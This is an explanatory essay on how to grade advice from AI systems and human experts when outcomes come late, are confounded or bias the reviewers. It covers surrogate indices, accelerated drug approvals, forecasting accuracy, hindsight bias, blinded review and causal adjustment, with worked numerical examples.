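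Closed lawsuits are also a poor sample of all lawsuits, because quick ones are overrepresented. According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases Pending, by Length of Time Pending*, 28.3 per cent of the 432,923 federal civil cases pending in September 2025 had been open for at least three years. If long cases are harder to win, a legal adviser's early record will look better than its final one.

A case can also end in a way that makes failure impossible. If a client sells the business in month ten, the recommendation can't fail in month twenty. Treating that client as lost to follow-up would overstate the failure rate, because it would mean assuming that the business could still have failed. The grader should count such endings as a separate outcome, which statisticians call a competing risk.

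Of the 76 failures among the 600 older recommendations, only 18 came in the first six months, so a six-month grade would have missed three-quarters of them. It could also rank two advisers in the wrong order. Suppose a second system's advice fails in 5 per cent of cases by month six and in 2 per cent of the remaining cases by month 24. It looks worse than the first system at six months (5 per cent against 3) but much better at 24 (6.9 per cent against 12.7). The grader should therefore check when earlier failures appeared, choose a grading window long enough to include most of them, and fix it before seeing any results. If a decision can't wait that long, a six-month grade is still useful if the grader labels it provisional and grades again at 24 months.

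### Early measurements in place of the outcome

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement used in place of the later outcome that matters to the grader, as when a doctor judges a treatment by blood pressure instead of strokes. The simplest kind is an early measurement of the same quantity, which *Evaluating for the long term (2026)*, a study of industry practice, calls an "autosurrogate". For example, the heat-pump maker could triple its first-year profit to estimate the three-year total.

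In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a good surrogate. Once we know the surrogate, also knowing which treatment somebody received should not help us predict the final outcome. For the blood-pressure drug, this means patients with the same blood pressure must have the same risk of stroke whether or not they took the drug. If the drug also damaged the heart in some way that blood pressure doesn't reflect, blood pressure would not meet the criterion.

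One measurement rarely captures everything a treatment does, so the economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining several into a surrogate index, a prediction of the long-term outcome. A grader could use such an index to judge after six months whether an AI adviser helps shops survive for five years.

1. From old records, the grader works out how five-year survival depended on early signs. To keep the sums short, take only one sign. Of shops whose sales rose in the first six months, 90 per cent were still open after five years, compared with 60 per cent of the others.
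2. The grader then gives the AI adviser to a random half of a new group of shops and waits six months. Sales rise at 60 per cent of the advised shops and 50 per cent of the rest.
3. The predicted survival rate is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 per cent with the adviser and 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75 per cent without it. The estimated benefit is 3 percentage points, four and a half years early.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index (2026)* lists three assumptions behind this. First, the comparison between the two groups must be free of confounding, which random assignment ensures. Second, Prentice's criterion must hold for the early signs together with what the grader already knew about each shop. Third, the link between early signs and survival must be the same in the new group as in the old records. This last assumption would fail if the records came from a boom and the new shops faced a recession.

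Prentice's criterion can fail in two ways. First, the advice can affect the outcome without affecting the early signs. Suppose the AI adviser raises sales by getting shops to borrow heavily and cut prices, and the debt lowers their chance of survival by 5 percentage points whatever their sales. True survival is then 73 per cent, so the adviser does harm although the index shows a benefit. Measuring debt as well would fix this, which is the reason to combine many early signs.

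The second problem is a hidden confounder, which adding more signs may not fix. Well-run shops have rising sales and also survive for other reasons, so the old records overstate how much rising sales improve a shop's chance of survival. If raising a shop's sales improves that chance by 10 percentage points instead of 30, the adviser's true benefit is 1 point instead of 3. Prentice's criterion fails here even though the adviser affects survival only through sales. The adviser's help moves some badly run shops into the rising-sales group, so the shops in that group that had the adviser are, on average, less likely to survive than those whose sales rose without it.

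*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices (2024)* warns that such confounding makes surrogate estimates too high. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, a change to a website increases use in the short term but drives people away in the long term.

The index has worked well where companies could check it. *Targeting for long-term outcomes (2020)* compared an index's estimate of a treatment's effect with the estimate from actual revenue over 18 months, and after the first month the two were indistinguishable. The modelling mattered, at least for this company, because choosing which customers to target by their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing.

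*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests (2023)*, a study at Netflix, concludes that faster testing is worth some loss of reliability. As a hypothetical example, a team that runs one test at a time and recognises 60 per cent of good changes after two weeks would find about three times as many in a year as a team that recognises 90 per cent but needs nine weeks for each test. This is a good argument for a streaming service, which can reverse a bad change the next month, but a much weaker one for advice about surgery, which often can't be undone.

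Checking Prentice's criterion requires past cases with both the early signs and the final outcome. Even then, the check covers only the kinds of advice given in those cases. If a new model gives a new kind of advice, that advice may affect the outcome in a way that didn't occur in any past case.

### Cancer drugs approved on early measures

Accelerated approval is probably the largest test of what happens when people act on a surrogate and check later. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020, each for one use of a drug, with trial results up to November 2024. Randomised trials had shown that patients lived longer for 27 of the approved uses (30 per cent) and had found no such benefit for 30 (33 per cent). Whether patients lived longer was still unknown for the other 33 (37 per cent).

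As with the recommendations on file, the success rate depends heavily on the open cases. It is 30 per cent among all the approvals but 47 per cent among those with an answer, and it could end up anywhere between 30 and 67 per cent. Waiting won't settle all of the 33 open cases, because 11 had been tested only in trials without a comparison group, which can't show whether patients would have lived as long on another treatment.

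Regular approval doesn't necessarily mean that a drug has been shown to extend survival either. The FDA had converted 51 of the 90, but only 25 of those had evidence of longer survival. It had converted the other 26 based on surrogates, so one early measurement had confirmed another. Evidence of longer survival seldom emerges after conversion. Tibau, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications*, looked at 77 approvals converted from 1992 to 2021. Confirmatory trials had shown a survival benefit for 25 at conversion, and that number had risen by only seven after a median of five years.

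*Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice*, an article in the biotechnology publication BioCentury, criticizes an earlier review of this kind. It argues that a trial's failure to show longer survival doesn't prove that the drug doesn't work, and that survival is often the wrong thing to measure. The first point is right, and it applies to the 30 approvals with no demonstrated benefit as well as to the 33 unknowns. A trial may be too small to detect a benefit, or patients in the comparison group may switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which hides part of its effect. A drug can also reduce patients' pain without extending their lives. In the cohort of 77, though, only nine confirmatory trials had shown a better quality of life at conversion, and four more did so later.

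*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable. It found that patients on most of the drugs studied did better in ordinary practice than patients on existing treatments. But three of its four authors work for the drug company Genentech, and because patients weren't randomly assigned, those on the new drugs may have been healthier to begin with.

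Acting on the early measurement saved lives. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave patients in Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, about 76,000 extra years of life between 2012 and 2022, at an added cost of $20.1 billion. Three approvals accounted for 68 per cent of those years. Nearly half of the 90 approvals brought no gain, and four appear to have shortened lives. If the regulator had waited for survival data, it would have avoided most of the waste, but patients would have lost most of the extra years of life.

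Anyone grading AI advice would do better to start the long measurement before acting on the short one. In Tibau and colleagues' study of approval times, drugs whose confirmatory trial was already under way at accelerated approval reached regular approval in a median of 2.8 years, compared with 5.6 for the others. Part of that gap may exist because companies start trials sooner for drugs they believe in. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* counted 67 US cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation, 18 of which had passed the deadline for it. Like a company whose drug is already approved, a firm that adopts an AI adviser on six-month results has a reason to delay the 24-month check, because by then the adviser is in use and the firm has more to lose than to gain from the result.

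### Whether short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy

Another shortcut is to grade the adviser instead of the advice. A client might trust an AI system's ten-year forecast because its six-month forecasts were accurate, but this is reasonable only if forecasting well at both ranges takes the same skill.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, some for the next few years and some as far ahead as 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on those 38 had almost no correlation with the forecasters' estimates of the long-term risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

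This result means that the forecasters who were more accurate on short-range questions were neither more nor less worried than the others about, say, a catastrophe by 2100. It can't show whether they were more accurate about 2100, because nobody knows that outcome yet. If the more accurate forecasters had agreed among themselves and disagreed with the rest, a client would have had some reason to side with them. They didn't, so the short-range record doesn't help a client choose between the long-range views.

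The accuracy scores were also a weak basis for telling participants apart. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and several of the 38 questions concerned AI progress, so one wrong belief about AI could lower a participant's scores on several questions. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, giving the actual results on four AI benchmarks average probabilities of 9.7 per cent and 24.6 per cent respectively. Both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50.

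Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Good short-range scores may therefore reflect little more than a habit of expecting things to stay as they are. That habit works well over two years in most subjects, but over twenty years it would miss most of the important changes.

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. As forecasts reached further ahead, accuracy also fell faster for borders, where specialists had no advantage at shorter range. This is modest support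 for using short-range records, provided that they concern the same subject. The evidence comes from human forecasts on two subjects in which change is rare, so it may not apply to an AI system advising on product launches.

The institute's next group of questions resolves in 2030, which will allow a direct comparison of accuracy at about three years and at eight. Until then, a client should treat an AI system's six-month record as evidence about its six-month forecasts, and should reject a system that does badly even at that range.

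### Scoring forecasters against each other

For some questions, the outcome will come too late to be useful or will never come. A grader can still give forecasters a reason to think hard by scoring them against other forecasters.

Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, grades forecasts without waiting for the outcome. The organiser splits skilled forecasters into two groups and scores each person by how close they come to the other group's median. If both groups try to be accurate, the best way to predict the other group's median is to work out the right answer. But suppose a forecaster has good private reasons to put a risk at 10 per cent and expects the other group's median to be 3 per cent. With squared error, reporting 10 per cent instead of 3 adds 0.07² = 0.0049 to their expected penalty. The method therefore discourages forecasters from dissenting when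 their dissent would be most useful.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that tries to avoid this. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed probability of closing. When it closes, the organiser treats the last forecast as if it were the outcome. Each forecaster is paid according to how much closer they moved the market to that forecast, measured by the log score, except the last few, who receive a flat fee.

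Suppose the market stands at 50 per cent, a forecaster moves it to 70 and the final forecast is 80. The payment is

(0.8 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.3) − (0.8 ln 0.5 + 0.2 ln 0.5) = −0.526 + 0.693 = 0.167.

If the final forecast had been 40 per cent, the forecaster would have lost 0.172.

Forecasters have reason to report honestly because the last forecaster has seen everything the others reported. Someone who believes the probability is 70 per cent should expect the final forecast to average 70 per cent too, since any reason to expect a higher one would be a reason to raise their own forecast now. They might still gain by misleading later forecasters, so the design relies on enough of those forecasters bringing independent information to outweigh a false report. People too close to the end for that to work are paid the flat fee. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium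 under these conditions, meaning that no forecaster can expect to do better by lying while everybody else is honest.

The proof assumes that the forecasters are fully rational, start from the same prior beliefs and have evidence that is independent given the true answer. AI systems trained on much the same text and reading the same news would badly violate the last condition. According to the paper, experiments with related methods are few and their results are mixed.

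An ordinary market that pays out at its own closing price has no such proof behind it. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth (2024)* likens it to a bubble, because the price has no fundamental value to return to. Researchers once ran a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, and settled it on final prices because the replications were late. The market correctly predicted 75 per cent of the results, but the traders had believed they were betting on the replications. Their accuracy is therefore no evidence for markets in which everybody knows that the payout will depend on the final price.

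All of these methods measure agreement with other well-informed forecasters. Forecasts that agree with theirs are often right, but not when everyone shares a mistake. For example, if every forecaster in the self-resolving market relies on the same outdated report, they might all put a risk at 5 per cent. A newcomer who knows the true figure is 30 per cent says so but convinces no one, and the market closes at 5 per cent. The newcomer loses 0.20. If the organiser had waited and paid according to the outcome, the same forecast would have gained 0.32 on average.

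## Reviewing medical, legal and strategic advice with hindsight

A grader with hundreds of outcomes can expect good and bad luck to average out, but a hospital looking into one death, or a client deciding whether to sue a lawyer, has only one case. Either can ask experts whether the advice was sound, but the experts usually already know how the case ended, and this affects their judgment of the advice.

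### What one failure shows about an adviser

Suppose good advisers succeed in 70 per cent of cases and poor ones in 50 per cent, and a client thinks their adviser is equally likely to be either. Then the advice fails. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the adviser is good becomes

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.15 / 0.40 = 37.5 per cent.

A success would have raised it to 58 per cent. Either way, the client learns little. Each result moves the logarithm of the odds by only about 0.08 in the right direction on average, and 95 per cent certainty requires a total move of 2.94, or roughly 35 independent cases. Few people consult the same surgeon or litigator 35 times, so it makes sense for clients to examine the reasoning behind the advice as well as the result.

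### How knowing the result distorts a review

The psychologist Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more likely after learning that it happened, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). He gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible endings. One group estimated the chance of each ending without knowing what had happened. Four other groups were each told that a different ending was the true one. Students who were told that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57 per cent on average, compared with 34 per cent for students who were told no ending. In all 24 comparisons across six versions of the experiment, students rated an ending as more likely if they had been told it was true than if they had been told no ending, by an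 average of 10.8 percentage points.

Telling people to ignore the ending hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked another group to answer as if they did not know what had happened, the average rise was still 9.2 points. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British won rated the relevance of British officers having learned caution only after defeats at 5.8 out of 7, while those who read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.1. A reviewer who knows that a patient died of a blood clot may likewise give too much weight to one line about a sore leg.

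Hindsight bias is well known, but its size is less certain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and the failures are from 2024 and 2025.

Outcome bias is a separate problem, because it can distort a reviewer's judgment of a decision even when they know the exact odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor performed a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life, but killed 8 per cent of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died. Across all the matched cases, the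 difference was 0.70. Each student rated both versions, and many said they had remembered their first answer and repeated it, so the true effect may well be larger.

Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether they should take the outcome into account. Seven said no, but all seven had shown the bias. In a later experiment, a fair roulette wheel settled a series of bets, so nobody could suspect the decision-maker of having extra information. A man who gave up a certain $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300 was rated 7.5 on a scale from −30 to 30 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

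Outcome bias has held up better in replications than hindsight bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues replicated it with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to psychological questions, includes a version of the heart operation scenario in which the successful operation carried an 8 per cent risk of death and the fatal one 2 per cent. People rated the riskier decision higher, at 1.66 after the success, compared with 0.88 for the safer decision after the death.

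Professionals also let a known outcome affect how they judge a decision. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient. They wrote a second version of each, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one became temporary, and asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28.

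Part of that shift could be reasonable. If a case summary does not mention how quickly the anaesthetist reacted, a permanent injury is some evidence of a slow reaction. The roulette bets rule out that explanation for students, but nobody can rule it out entirely for a medical file. Still, a change of about 30 points seems far more than such a clue could justify.

*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, a 2023 experiment, found a similar effect in the grading of trainees. Sixty-two Dutch supervisors of trainee general practitioners scored diagnostic decisions in cases that differed only in the last sentence, which gave the outcome. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did not, on a scale where 5 or less meant insufficient.

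### Language models as reviewers

A company with thousands of answers to review would probably have a language model do most of the reviewing. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites two studies suggesting that the model would also show hindsight bias. In 2024, Almeida and colleagues repeated a study of hindsight in judgements of legal responsibility and found much larger effects in language models than in people. In 2026, Matsuura and colleagues found that models' judgements shifted when the models could see a patient's complete timeline.

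Nakayashiki's own experiment tested the lessons that 11 models drew from bad luck. Each model read about a run in which an agent had chosen the more reliable of two tools, which then failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson, and a fresh session of the same model was given that lesson and chose a tool for the next run. Although this session could see both tools' full records, it chose the less reliable tool 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when it had an irrelevant note instead of the lesson. Much of the effect came from cases where the record left out whether failures were independent. In those cases, a recent failure could reasonably suggest a fault.

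Bad luck clearly affected the choices of six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. For the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the experiment ruled out an effect of ten percentage points or more. Adding an instruction to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand reduced the overall rate of wrong choices from 11.6 to 7.5 per cent. This was a better result than Fischhoff got by instructing his students, but most of the wrong choices remained.

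Other hints can sway an AI judge even when it has the evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that confirmed a database transfer had moved all 200 rows but still failed the run because it deferred to a supposed expert's false assessment. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied how earlier scores influence AI judges. It tested an explicit warning and step-by-step reasoning as remedies on one model and task, and neither helped.

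These experiments are only indirect evidence about grading advice. A direct test would repeat what Caplan and colleagues did, but give an AI judge the same file with a good outcome and with a bad one. A company can run this test on its own files in an afternoon, and should do so before relying on the judge for real reviews. A model also has an advantage over a human reviewer because a fresh session can grade the file without knowing the outcome. This advantage disappears if the case was in the news before the model's training cutoff.

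### A two-stage review

Since warnings work so poorly, the safer course is to keep the result from reviewers until they have committed themselves. A review could go like this:

1. Pick cases without regard to how they ended, or mix every failure with several successes.
2. Have somebody who will not be grading rebuild the file as it stood on the day of the advice. If the adviser kept a dated record, most of this work is already done.
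3. Give the file to at least two reviewers, who work separately. Each grades the reasoning, says what they would have advised, and puts a probability on the main outcomes.
4. Reveal the result. Reviewers may give a second grade, but must write down what changed their mind. Keep both grades.
5. Compare the reviewers' first grades with one another.

It is easy to forget to review decisions that turned out well. Baron and Hershey remark that we do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into them. If a hospital reviews only deaths, removing the outcome from the file won't blind the reviewers, because they already know that the patient died. Reviewing successes also catches mistakes that the outcome doesn't reveal. A patient who recovers after losing a healthy appendix looks like a success, but the scan and blood tests in the file may show that the surgeon had no good reason to operate.

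A reviewer rebuilding the file should collect everything dated before the advice, including documents that now seem irrelevant. Someone who knows the outcome and picks the "relevant" documents will favor those that fit it, as Fischhoff's students did. Hospital discharge summaries are especially misleading because doctors write them after settling on a diagnosis. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) examines this kind of problem in medical AI tests built from hospital records.

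The Credentialing Resource Center's *Reduce outcome bias through focused reviewer questions* suggests that the person who screens a hospital case should write specific questions about the care for the reviewer. This keeps attention on the process, but the screener knows the outcome and can reveal it in the questions. For example, "Should the doctor have ordered a scan of the leg?" gives away the blood clot. It would be better to write the questions from the rebuilt file, or to use the same list for every case of that kind.

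Raw agreement between reviewers can look better than it is. Suppose two reviewers grade 100 files as sound or unsound. They both call 70 sound and 10 unsound, and split on the other 20, ten each way. They agree on 80 per cent of files. But each calls 80 per cent of files sound, so they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

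(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

That is too low to let one reviewer decide anyone's career, but averaging the grades of several reviewers gives a more reliable result. If the correlation between two reviewers' grades is 0.4, the average grade from three reviewers has a reliability of (3 × 0.4) / (1 + 2 × 0.4) = 0.67, and the average from five has a reliability of 0.77. A reliability of 1 would mean that a second panel of the same size would rank the files identically.

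High agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are right. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthetists who reviewed 48 reports agreed about the quality of care significantly more than chance would explain. But every report described a mishap, which could have biased the reviewers in the same way and made them more likely to agree. The comparison should therefore use the grades given before the result was known.

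### What the result can properly add

Outcomes are sometimes evidence about the advice itself, and Baron and Hershey describe two legitimate ways to use them. A reviewer who knows less than the adviser did can treat a bad result as a sign that the adviser had, or should have had, some reason for doubt. The result can also improve estimates of the odds in similar cases.

The firm that entered the heat-pump market on an AI system's advice illustrates the first use. Suppose the market leader cuts its prices by a third and the firm loses money. The reviewers had graded the memo as sound. When they look into the price cut, they find that the leader had announced a large new factory in December 2026, a month before the memo described the leader as slow to respond. Lowering the grade is fair because the AI system could have found the announcement with one search at the time. If the leader had instead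 decided on the price cut in a private meeting in June 2027, the grade should stay the same.

After almost any failure, reviewers can find something that the adviser could have checked. They should count a fact as checkable only if a careful adviser would have looked it up, given the effort required and the hundreds of other facts that might have mattered. They can test this judgment on memos that led to good results. If nearly all of those memos also omitted competitors' building plans, the firm should add the check to its instructions, but it has little reason to fault this memo in particular.

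The second use matters most for rare events. Suppose a surgeon puts the risk of death from an operation at 2 per cent. The hospital is 80 per cent confident in this figure and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the risk is really 10 per cent. If the next patient dies, the probability that the surgeon's figure is right falls to

(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10) = 0.016 / 0.036 = 44 per cent.

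One death has therefore nearly halved the hospital's confidence in the estimate, a much larger change than in the example of the 70 per cent adviser. The surgeon may still have been right to say 2 per cent, if that was the best estimate from the evidence available before the operation. The hospital should use a higher figure for the next patient, but this doesn't necessarily mean it should give the surgeon's earlier advice a lower grade.

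### Medicine: case review and autopsy

When a patient dies, reviewers know that treatment failed, but often not why. An autopsy can show whether the doctor diagnosed the wrong disease or diagnosed the right one and was unlucky, so it is a good way to check a recorded diagnosis. Suppose an AI system puts the chance of pneumonia at 80 per cent and the chance of a blood clot in the lung at 15 per cent, the patient dies, and the pathologist finds a clot. The system's forecast gets a bad score. Reviewers should judge its reasoning separately, by deciding from the file alone, before they learn the autopsy result, whether the patient's oxygen level and swollen leg made 15 per cent too low.

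Ideally, the pathologist should record the findings before reading the AI system's diagnosis, for the same reason that a resolver should not see the forecast. An autopsy can also reveal things that could not have been found while the patient was alive, such as a tumour a few millimetres across that did not show on the scan the doctor had.

Autopsies also give a skewed sample. They cover only patients who died, and doctors may be more likely to request one when a death puzzles them. If ten autopsies reveal four wrong diagnoses, the error rate among all the hospital's patients could be far below 40 per cent. Autopsies also miss wrong diagnoses in patients who recovered on their own. To estimate its error rate, a hospital has to review a random sample of patient files, using autopsy results as extra evidence where they exist.

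### Law: forecasts and retrials

Lawyers constantly predict how their cases will end, so part of their advice can be graded without judging the reasoning. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers with a case set for trial to state their minimum goal and their chance of achieving it. The lawyers were overconfident. According to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*, those who put their chance at 86 to 100 per cent reached their goal only 70 per cent of the time. Charles Sturt University's *Lawyer confidence is no reliable predictor of case outcome* reports that lawyers with more years in practice were no better calibrated.

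This pattern could not have been seen in any single case, because a lawyer who gives a 90 per cent chance of winning and then loses can always attribute the loss to the jury. It also suggests caution about judging an AI system against lawyers' opinions of their own cases. But the scores measure only the accuracy of the forecast, and a lawyer whose mistakes lose a case may still have predicted the loss accurately.

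In the United States, a client who sues a lawyer for malpractice over a lost case usually has to prove both that the lawyer was careless and that the client would have done better with a careful one. To decide the second point, the new court in effect tries the original case again, with the witness the lawyer forgot to call or the claim the lawyer filed too late. Lawyers call this the "case within a case".

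The method is useful because it requires a judgment about what would have happened if the lawyer had done competent work, instead of assuming that a lost case was winnable. It also separates the quality of the lawyer's work from its effect on the outcome. If the original claim was hopeless, the client loses the malpractice suit even if the lawyer's work was dreadful, so a lawyer's victory in such a suit doesn't prove that the advice was good.

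The retrial has serious faults as a way of grading advice, though. Witnesses forget things, and the jurors know that they are there because something went wrong. The answer is also normally yes or no. Suppose a lawyer missed a deadline and the client lost a 40 per cent chance of winning $1 million. That chance was worth $400,000, but a court that asks whether the client would probably have won will award nothing. If the chance was 60 per cent, the court will award the full million. English courts often avoid this all-or-nothing result by valuing the lost chance itself.

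A grader of AI advice could likewise give one panel of lawyers the case with the AI system's argument and another panel the case with the argument the system left out, tell neither panel the real verdict, and ask both for the chance of winning. If the averages are 35 and 55 per cent, the omission reduced the client's chance of winning by about 20 percentage points. That figure is only as reliable as the panels' estimates. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues' results give reason to doubt such estimates, although panel members at least have no client of their own to be hopeful about.

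### Strategy: graded intelligence forecasts

A government can't easily tell whether a war would have started under another policy, but it can grade the forecasts behind the strategic advice it received. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) graded 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports. Mandel's article in Policy Options gives as one example a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The forecasts' calibration and discrimination were both very good, and senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

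*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found that the analysts did as well on the reports' key judgements as on the rest. This counts against the idea that they did well mostly by predicting easy things, such as the absence of war. But the study could put numbers on only 2,013 of its initial 3,622 forecasts, those that used words such as "likely". The other forecasts, about 44 per cent, went unscored, much like the estimate on Yugoslavia that Kent's colleagues approved. If analysts were vaguest where they were least sure, the published scores overstate their accuracy.

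The analysts in the follow-up were underconfident, whereas the lawyers were overconfident. This may be because lawyers have clients to reassure and cases to win, while intelligence analysts are more likely to suffer for a confident mistake than for excessive caution. In both groups, scoring hundreds of forecasts revealed a bias that reviewers would struggle to see in a single file.

None of these scores measures the quality of a recommendation. An analyst may correctly give an invasion a 10 per cent chance and then advise moving troops in a way that provokes one. Somebody still has to read the reasoning behind the recommendation to assess it.

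### When reviewers can't judge the reasoning

People started judging experts by outcomes because they could not tell whether the experts' answers were any good. Blinded review, which hides the outcome and asks reviewers to judge the reasoning, seems to bring that problem back. The problem is worse when an AI system knows more than its reviewers and writes fluently, because they may reward the fluency. The system's written reasons may also not be the ones that produced its recommendation.

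The objection is correct if reviewers do no better than chance, but they don't have to do much better to be useful. Take the advisers who succeed 70 and 50 per cent of the time. Suppose a blinded reviewer passes 60 per cent of the good adviser's files and 40 per cent of the poor one's, which is hardly impressive. A fail from this reviewer lowers an even prior to 40 per cent that the adviser is good, almost the same as the 37.5 per cent after a bad outcome. If the advice fails both ways, and the two signals are independent for each kind of adviser, the probability drops to

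(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.12 / 0.42 = 29 per cent.

So even a weak review can add about as much information as the result did, but only if the reviewer hasn't seen the result. Otherwise the review partly reflects the result, and the grader counts the same bad luck twice.

The grader still has to find out whether the reviewers are better than chance, and checking their grades against later outcomes is slow. If half the files come from each adviser and the reviewer's grades depend only on which adviser wrote the file, advice that passed would succeed 62 per cent of the time and advice that failed 58 per cent. An 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap would require about 4,700 files.

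A much quicker way to test reviewers is to plant mistakes. The grader takes some files containing sound advice, puts a serious error into half of them, such as a wrong dose or an overruled precedent, and mixes them in with the rest. About 190 files would be enough to detect the difference if a reviewer passes 60 per cent of the sound ones and 40 per cent of the altered ones. Reviewers who fail this test should not grade reasoning. Passing it shows only that they can find the kinds of error the grader thought to plant, and an AI system that outperforms its reviewers may make other kinds. For advice from such a system, reviewers can check the facts, calculations and citations, but the grader will have to give more weight to outcomes and wait for enough of them.

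## Estimating what other advice would have brought

To credit or blame advice, the grader has to estimate what the other option would have brought. Collecting more outcomes doesn't help if none of them shows this. Data on a thousand patients who had an operation show how people fare after surgery, but not how the same patients would have fared without it.

### Two potential outcomes, one of them missing

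Statisticians describe the problem by giving each person two potential outcomes. Let *Y*(1) be what happens to a patient who follows the advice and *Y*(0) what happens to the same patient otherwise, with 1 for recovery and 0 for no recovery. The effect of the advice on that patient is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). If *T* is 1 for patients who follow the advice and 0 for the rest, the grader sees

*Y* = *T* × *Y*(1) + (1 − *T*) × *Y*(0),

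which is always one of the two potential outcomes and never both.

Graders therefore usually try to estimate the average effect over a group, but they can't determine even that from outcomes alone. Suppose 1,000 patients follow an AI system's advice and 580 recover, while another 1,000 don't follow it and 720 recover. Had all 2,000 followed it, anywhere from none to all of the second thousand might have recovered, so the overall recovery rate could have been anything from 29 to 79 per cent. Had nobody followed it, the rate could have been anything from 36 to 86 per cent. The average effect therefore lies somewhere between −57 and +43 percentage points. With a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so the grader needs an assumption or an experiment to learn whether the advice helped.

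### When good advice looks harmful

Here are the same 2,000 patients, divided by how ill they were before they asked for advice.

| Patients | Followed the advice | Of these, recovered | Did not follow it | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 400 (50%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Mild | 200 | 180 (90%) | 800 | 640 (80%) |
| All | 1,000 | 580 (58%) | 1,000 | 720 (72%) |

The bottom row makes the advice look harmful, since patients who followed it recovered less often by 14 points. But in both groups, patients who followed it recovered more often by 10 points. Severity is a confounder here because it made patients more likely to follow the advice and less likely to recover. (Statisticians call a reversal like this Simpson's paradox.)

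One remedy is adjustment, in which the grader works out the recovery rates separately for severe and mild patients, then averages them using each group's share of all patients, which is one half. If everybody had followed the advice, 70 per cent would have recovered (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 90). If nobody had followed it, 60 per cent would have recovered (0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 80). The estimated effect of following the advice is therefore 10 percentage points.

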